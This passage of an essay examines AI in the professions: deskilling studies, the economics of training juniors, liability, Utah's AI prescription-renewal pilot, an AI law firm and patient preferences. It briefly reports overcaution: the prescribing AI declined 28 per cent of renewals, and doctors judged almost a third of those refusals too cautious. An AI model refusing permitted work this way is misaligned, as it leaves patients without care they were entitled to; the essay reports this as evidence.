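Training with computers has had more encouraging results in chess, where it raised players' Elo ratings by roughly 11 points a year, with most of the gains among weaker players. A chess computer takes the place of the opponent, so the player still has to find her own moves. A law student could similarly argue her side of a case against an LLM, and would probably learn more than by asking it to write the argument for her.

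AI can also teach people on the job without anyone intending it to. When the AI advising the customer service agents in Autor's example broke down, the agents still handled chats faster than they had before they started using it. Some of that improvement will have come from ordinary experience, but they could clearly still work without the AI.

The closest evidence for the professions comes from a three-month experiment with practising patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues. AI improved the lawyers' drafts. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who hadn't. Juniors who had used it did no better on average than those who hadn't, but more of them did either well or badly. The researchers think that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. A partner who saw only the AI-assisted drafts would have had trouble telling the two groups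 apart.

### Why training may stop paying

Trainees can only learn if somebody takes them on. Suppose a trainee lawyer costs her firm £50,000 a year for four years, after subtracting what clients pay for her work. For the next ten years, she earns the firm £30,000 a year more than she costs. The firm spends £200,000 and gets back £300,000, so it trains her.

Clients used to pay indirectly for much of a trainee's education, because they were billed for the documents she summarised. If AI summarises them, the firm has less income to cover her salary and the time senior lawyers spend correcting her work. If her net cost rises to 80 a year, the firm will spend 320 over four years to get back 300, and a firm that works this out will stop hiring trainees. It will still need senior lawyers in ten years, but it can hope to hire them from other firms.

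Relying on that hope was already a problem before AI. Training her has a net cost of 50 a year, so the firm recovers its 200 only if she stays for nearly seven years afterward. A rival that trains nobody could offer her 15 a year more and still make 15 a year from her. If her own firm has to match the offer, it gets back only 150 of its 200.

The training may still be worthwhile for everyone taken together. If her work is worth another 20 a year in better pay for her and better service to her clients, the training yields 500 over the ten years. That is more than the 320 the firm pays for it, but the firm doesn't receive the full 500.

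Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, compares a profession's expertise to a shared pasture. A firm that hires no beginners keeps all the savings, while every firm that needs experts shares the resulting shortage. A lack of trainees stays hidden much longer than overgrazing, which shows within a few seasons. Lovett presents the loss of expertise across a whole profession as a prediction, not yet observed, although hiring of young workers has already slowed in occupations exposed to AI.

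AI could also increase what a firm gets back from training. If a senior lawyer does more work with AI, she may return 35 a year instead of 30, and the firm then gets back 350 for its 320. The firm comes out ahead if she returns anything above 32 a year. Whether firms keep training may therefore depend on whether AI raises the value of seniors faster than it takes paid work from juniors, and nobody has measured the two together.

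The danger also varies between professions. Lovett expects less trouble in nursing and the building trades, where beginners learn through physical work, and most in professions without strong licensing. A licensing body can require years of supervised practice even if this is unprofitable for the employer. Illustrators have no such body, and they often learn by doing small, dull paid commissions. If a plumber uses AI to draw a tap for a website, a beginner loses both the fee and the practice.

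### Working and being examined without AI

Most proposed remedies have people do some of the work without AI. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) want hospitals to schedule periods with the software off, in real work or in simulation, and to track how doctors perform with and without it. If the software finds growths that doctors miss, practicing without it on real patients may leave some undetected, so simulation is the better choice where a good simulator exists.

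Ke and colleagues propose that students first show they can reason alone, then practise finding errors in an AI's answers, and only later learn to work with it. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, which draws lessons from aviation, likewise suggests restricting AI in clinical care until trainees have basic competence. The BMJ article recommends that trainees list their own diagnoses before they look at the AI's. This might make care slightly worse for current patients, since doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues did slightly better when they saw the AI's opinion first. The difference may be due to chance, but a hospital that considered only its current patients would have no reason to let trainees go first.

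Exams without AI might do more for students' skills than any rule about practice, because they give students a reason not to copy. *AI In Dental Education* holds dental schools responsible when students advance without showing that they can do the work alone. Yao's own study offers some support for such exams. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete with nothing to stop them using AI. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so the study relies on likely signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among ordinary users, those with stronger signs improved slightly less after ChatGPT came out. Among people who had qualified for major contests that ban AI, the link was weaker and could be due to chance. The contests may select people who use AI to help them practise rather than to solve the problems for them, or very good programmers may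 improve however they practise.

Other remedies change the AI tool or how teachers discuss it with students. At the University of Cincinnati, teachers were upset that medical students were handing in reflective essays written by ChatGPT. Laurah Turner, who runs AI in education there, adapted an AI coach to lead students through the reflection, but there are no results yet. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* describes DEFT-AI, a scheme for supervisors that covers diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching before making a recommendation about using AI. Students can get around a tool that asks questions by opening another that answers them, and most people in Liu's second experiment went straight for the answer when they could. A tutor that asks questions therefore probably needs to be combined with the exam.

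### Skills that nobody misses

Few adults can do long division quickly, and this rarely harms them. Perhaps professionals could also do without much of what they fear losing. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation", and cite calculators and autopilots as examples. If software detects growths, a doctor can concentrate on making sure she has seen the whole lining of the bowel.

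*Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade told a conference he used to worry about how young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would cope with complications. "They don't know how to open the abdomen," he recalled thinking. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, surgeons can deal with many such complications without opening the abdomen. He was right not to panic, but the new methods took years to arrive and did not help patients who needed the old skill in the meantime.

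*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, suggests that the software may draw doctors' attention towards trivial growths. According to the letter, doctors found significantly more large adenomas in the rooms without AI, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. That is one reading of one hospital's figures, and a randomised trial would test it better.

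The comparison with arithmetic also depends on calculators being right. Somebody who can't do long division can check one calculator against another. A lawyer who has never written a brief will find it much harder to notice what an AI's brief has left out, since writing briefs is how lawyers learn what belongs in one. Lovett's argument depends on AI continuing to need this kind of check. If Emanuel and his co-authors are right that, in at least some tasks, doctors will soon add more mistakes than they catch, losing the skill of checking in those tasks will do patients little harm.

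Ending training too early is a harder mistake to correct, however, than continuing it too long. A profession that keeps training people it turns out not to need wastes money and some of their time. If it stops too early, it may not discover the mistake for a decade, when its senior members retire, and it will then need years to train new ones, with fewer people left to teach them.

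## Who answers for the result, and what patients and clients want from a person

Some people would still want a person to make certain decisions even if AI made better ones and nobody missed the professionals' old skills. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made the best-known case for this in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

### Weizenbaum's judges and psychiatrists

In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements back into questions. If a woman typed that she was unhappy, the reply might be a question about whether coming here would help her not to be unhappy. Weizenbaum's secretary knew it was only a program, but she asked him to leave the room while she used it. Some psychiatrists proposed using such programs to treat patients where therapists were scarce, which appalled Weizenbaum.

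The AI researcher John McCarthy asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered that there was nothing. Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question, because people should keep some tasks for themselves whether or not computers can do them. Since a computer has never lived a human life, he considered its intelligence alien to human concerns, and he thought that judging or treating someone requires another person's respect and understanding.

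He combined two arguments. The first was that nobody knew how to make a computer wise, so nobody should yet give computers tasks that require wisdom. The second was that even a correct decision can wrong a person if whoever or whatever made it was incapable of understanding her. Good test results can weaken the first argument but have no bearing on the second.

But rejecting AI where it makes better decisions also harms people. If the bail model that Kleinberg and colleagues studied is as good as it seems, keeping the decision with judges leaves people in jail who could safely be at home. Keeping AI out of therapy can do similar harm. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth (2025) tested a therapy chatbot in a randomised trial with 210 adults, and symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among those who used it. The control group was on a waiting list, so the trial doesn't show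 that the chatbot matches a therapist, but for many people the alternative is also a waiting list. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, as Weizenbaum would have wanted. Whether the ban protects people with depression depends partly on whether they can find a therapist.

His case is better for judges than for psychiatrists, because a patient can choose a chatbot and stop using it, while a defendant can't choose his judge. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI systems to write, interpret and administer law, which would be a problem for any theory that bases the legitimacy of legal institutions on their human origins. A court could compromise by letting a model order releases, so that some people go home sooner, but requiring a judge for every detention.

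### What answering for a result involves

A doctor who renews a prescription owes the patient a duty of care. If she carelessly overlooks a dangerous interaction, the patient can sue her, and her insurer will pay any damages. The licensing board can take away her licence, which protects her next patients. The patient can also ask her why it happened, and may get an explanation or an apology.

A company that runs an AI system can take on most of the responsibility for its results. When an Air Canada chatbot gave a bereaved passenger wrong information about fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay compensation. A regulator can also withdraw approval for software, which protects every user at once.

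A model's reasons are harder to get, because its account of how it reached an answer can be wrong. People's accounts can also be incomplete. The judges in the war-crimes experiment never mentioned sympathy, though it seems to have swayed them.

A company also risks less than a doctor, who can insure against damages but not against losing her licence. If an AI system makes a harmful mistake in one renewal in 10,000, and each mistake costs $20,000 in damages, the company can cover the damages by adding $2 to the price of each renewal.

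### The responsibility gap and the person who takes the blame

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". People usually blame someone only for what they could foresee and control. Neither the makers nor the user of a learning system can foresee everything it will do, so when it causes harm there may be nobody it is fair to blame. Kolt quotes Weizenbaum, who called the programmer the sole "lawgiver" of the universe inside the program. Kolt thinks this held for decades, but that programmers are now beginning to hand that authority over to AI.

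When an AI system causes harm, it is easier to decide who should pay than who is to blame. Many legal systems make dog owners pay even for bites they couldn't have foreseen, and a legislature could treat the companies that run AI systems the same way. But a family whose father died after a wrong dose may want someone to admit to a mistake, and a payment won't give them that.

Putting a person in charge of an AI system gives the public someone to hold responsible, but the anthropologist Madeleine Elish warned that this person can become a "moral crumple zone". She absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The safety driver, who police said had been streaming a television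 show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, but her job required her to stay alert for hours while rarely having to intervene.

A doctor who has to approve 200 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. The experiments on automation bias suggest that even experienced doctors would miss many errors at that pace. It seems fair to hold a supervisor responsible only for what she had the time and information to check, and the company responsible for the rest.

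### Prescriptions in Utah

Supporters of AI prescribing want to update the laws that allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). Utah's pilot with Doctronic is the main American test of setting such rules aside.

A patient pays $4 and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The AI looks up the latest prescription, asks about side effects, other drugs and recent tests, and then either approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires doctors to check the first 250 renewals in advance, the next 1,000 afterwards, and later only 5 to 10 per cent a month.

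Utah has therefore permitted replacement, but it had not happened by August. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found the pilot still in its first phase after seven months, with doctors reviewing the AI's decisions. It also describes a second phase with less review than the agreement sets out, covering a sample of 10 per cent of cases.

The company has publicly claimed 97 per cent agreement with doctors. In the first five months, the first doctor to review a renewal the AI recommended agreed 91 per cent of the time. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and 97 per cent is the share of renewals that at least one of them found appropriate. Because the second doctor saw only the cases the first had queried, this step could raise the figure but not lower it. The AI also declined to renew in 28 per cent of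 cases, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in almost a third of those.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports, from data that journalists obtained, that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and there were safety concerns. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's figures for the state.

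The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after its launch and wanted it halted. In an April letter to the state, the board argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment, because a patient may have developed side effects or need a different dose. Some of the drugs also require blood tests, and researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine found no public evidence that the system can see the results. But doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient too, as Doctronic pointed out in its proposal to the state.

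### Who answers in Utah

The agreement makes Doctronic fully responsible for running the system and preserves patients' right to sue. Utah will not discipline a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient. This protects doctors from being blamed for errors they had little control over, but it also means that a prescription may carry the name of a doctor who did not judge the case and whom the state won't hold to account for it.

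Suing may be difficult in practice. According to Nonalgorithmic, Doctronic's terms of service deny that any doctor–patient relationship exists, cap damages and require individual arbitration. They also excuse the company from the usual duty to keep a medical record and give the patient access to it, which could deprive her of evidence. Some of this may have changed, since the State of Utah lists new terms "to clarify liability" and stronger record requirements among its improvements to the pilot.

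Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. Michelle Mello, a law professor at Stanford, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts haven't worked out who is liable for an AI's mistakes, mostly because nobody has asked them to. She considers most of the drugs involved low risk, but warns that a small approval can quickly lead to a much larger role for AI than anyone intended.

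In April, Utah let another company, Legion Health, use AI to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state approved three more pilots in October, which could eventually provide care plans and drugs with no human review. The acne service is one of them, and its doctors' reviews come in three stages. Doctronic's own agreement was due to end in October 2026, with one possible extension of up to a year. Nonalgorithmic described the service as running in November, so the state has presumably extended the agreement.

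Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a different approach, a model state law from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, that would license the AI provider itself. Under the bill, a company whose AI treats a patient would have a provider–patient relationship with her, which Doctronic's terms deny. To earn a full licence, the AI would have to do at least as well as a reasonably careful human clinician. But if the state failed to decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically get a provisional licence on its own sworn statement. Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions this year but did not pass them, and the AMA opposes licensing AI as a physician.

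Payment for AI care is as unsettled as liability, according to Axios. Utah's patients pay small fees themselves, either $4 per renewal or $4.99 and up per month for the acne service. Companies can offer simple, high-volume care at those prices, but a patient with a complicated illness will probably need an insurer to pay.

### A law firm built on AI

England allows AI to do legal work but still holds solicitors accountable for it in the usual way. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which licenses law firms there, authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm to provide its services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, and charged as little as £2 for a letter. The client has to approve each step, and the system can't propose case law, so it can't add invented precedents to a claim. Named solicitors are responsible for everything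 it produces. Its co-founder Philip Young, a solicitor, planned to check every document at first and only a sample later. Once he does, AI will have replaced the lawyer for the unchecked documents, although a solicitor could still lose his licence over them.

English law reserves certain legal work, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people and firms, but anyone, including a company, may give general legal advice. American states are usually stricter. They prohibit people without a law licence from practising law, which generally includes advising someone on her own case, though definitions vary. A chatbot can explain what an eviction notice is, but if it tells a tenant which defence to use, a state could argue that the company behind it is practising law.

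Regulators can also use consumer law. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human one. The company agreed to pay $193,000. The order deals with the advertising and doesn't settle whether software may give legal advice.

These rules protect clients from bad advice, but they also protect lawyers from competition, as Arrow observed of medical licences. The English approach avoids some of that problem, because a small business gets cheap help and can still complain about the solicitor responsible.

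### Kind words from a machine

Patients can also want a doctor's attention. John Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 medical questions from a public Reddit forum and compared verified doctors' replies with ChatGPT's. Health professionals who didn't know which was which rated 45 per cent of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, against under 5 per cent of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers writing short answers to strangers, and ChatGPT's replies were about four times as long. In 13 of the 15 studies in a later review by Alastair Howcroft and colleagues (2025), AI chatbots were rated as more empathetic than health professionals. These studies mostly judged written replies, so they don't show how AI compares with a doctor caring for a patient in person.

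People find the same words less kind when they think a machine wrote them. Moritz Reis and colleagues (2024) showed people identical medical advice, described as coming from a doctor, from AI or from a doctor using AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they were told AI was involved, even alongside a doctor. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in nine experiments with more than 6,000 people. It came mainly from replies that offered shared feeling and care, rather than those that showed understanding.

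This is the same pattern as with the AI label on art, but the consequence is more practical in medicine. A clinic that sends AI-written messages under a doctor's name will get the higher ratings by deceiving its patients, and will lose part of that benefit if it tells them the truth.

### When patients see AI correct an expert

AI can also change how patients see the professional. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine they were patients while watching a video of a technician scanning a leg for a blood clot. The technician worked with reference material, with an AI that monitored the whole scan, or with an AI that the technician could ask for help. In some videos the technician made a mistake, but corrected it and finished with a good scan.

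Viewers trusted the technician less after a mistake, even when AI had caught it and the patient was no worse off. The technician's mistakes hardly affected their trust in the AI. Adding data from 157 people in an earlier experiment on academic advising gave the same results. Viewers also rated the technician as more expert when the AI monitored every scan than when the technician had to ask for monitoring.

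It is reasonable to think less of someone who makes a mistake. But if people trust a professional less after every correction, she has a reason to hide the corrections or avoid the tool. Constant monitoring might reduce that temptation, since it doesn't look like an admission of doubt. However, the participants only watched videos, and real patients may judge a technician they have talked to more kindly.

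### A fair hearing

People in court also care about how the court treats them. The psychologist Tom Tyler found in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people's views of the police and courts depended heavily on whether the procedure had seemed fair, not only on whether they had won. In an experiment by Allan Lind and colleagues (1990), people thought a decision was fairer if they could give their opinion, even when the decision had already been made and their opinion couldn't change it.

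In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that Americans who read about legal cases thought proceedings before a human judge were fairer than proceedings before an AI. The gap shrank when the AI gave the person a hearing or explained its decision in a way people could follow. The difference seemed to come more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that people can't be heard by a machine.

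Those doubts could fade if AI judges built up a good record, and a court could offer AI hearings to people who now get none. But these readers were imagining a case, and someone about to lose custody of a child may feel differently. Better accuracy also would not help a litigant who wants the person with power over her to have to look at her while using that power.

### Will the preference fade?

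Some of the preference for people probably comes from unfamiliarity with machines. People who doubt a machine's competence can change their minds, and many already take their worries to chatbots. The preference for being cared about may last longer, because it doesn't rest on a mistake. If a patient believes that a chatbot's sympathy has no feeling behind it, more accurate answers won't give her a reason to change her mind, though the lack of feeling might come to bother her less, as it did ELIZA's users.

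How much a patient needs a person's attention depends on why he came. That attention is mostly an extra when he is renewing a prescription, but it is a large part of what he needs when a doctor tells him he is dying. A hospital that replaced the doctor with a machine that sounded kinder might get higher empathy scores and still give the patient less than he wanted.

As AI gets cheaper, a person's time will also become relatively more expensive. If insurers treat seeing a person as a preference, patients who want to see one will have to pay for it themselves. Poorer patients would then get accurate care from machines, but only richer patients would also have a person to talk to and to blame.
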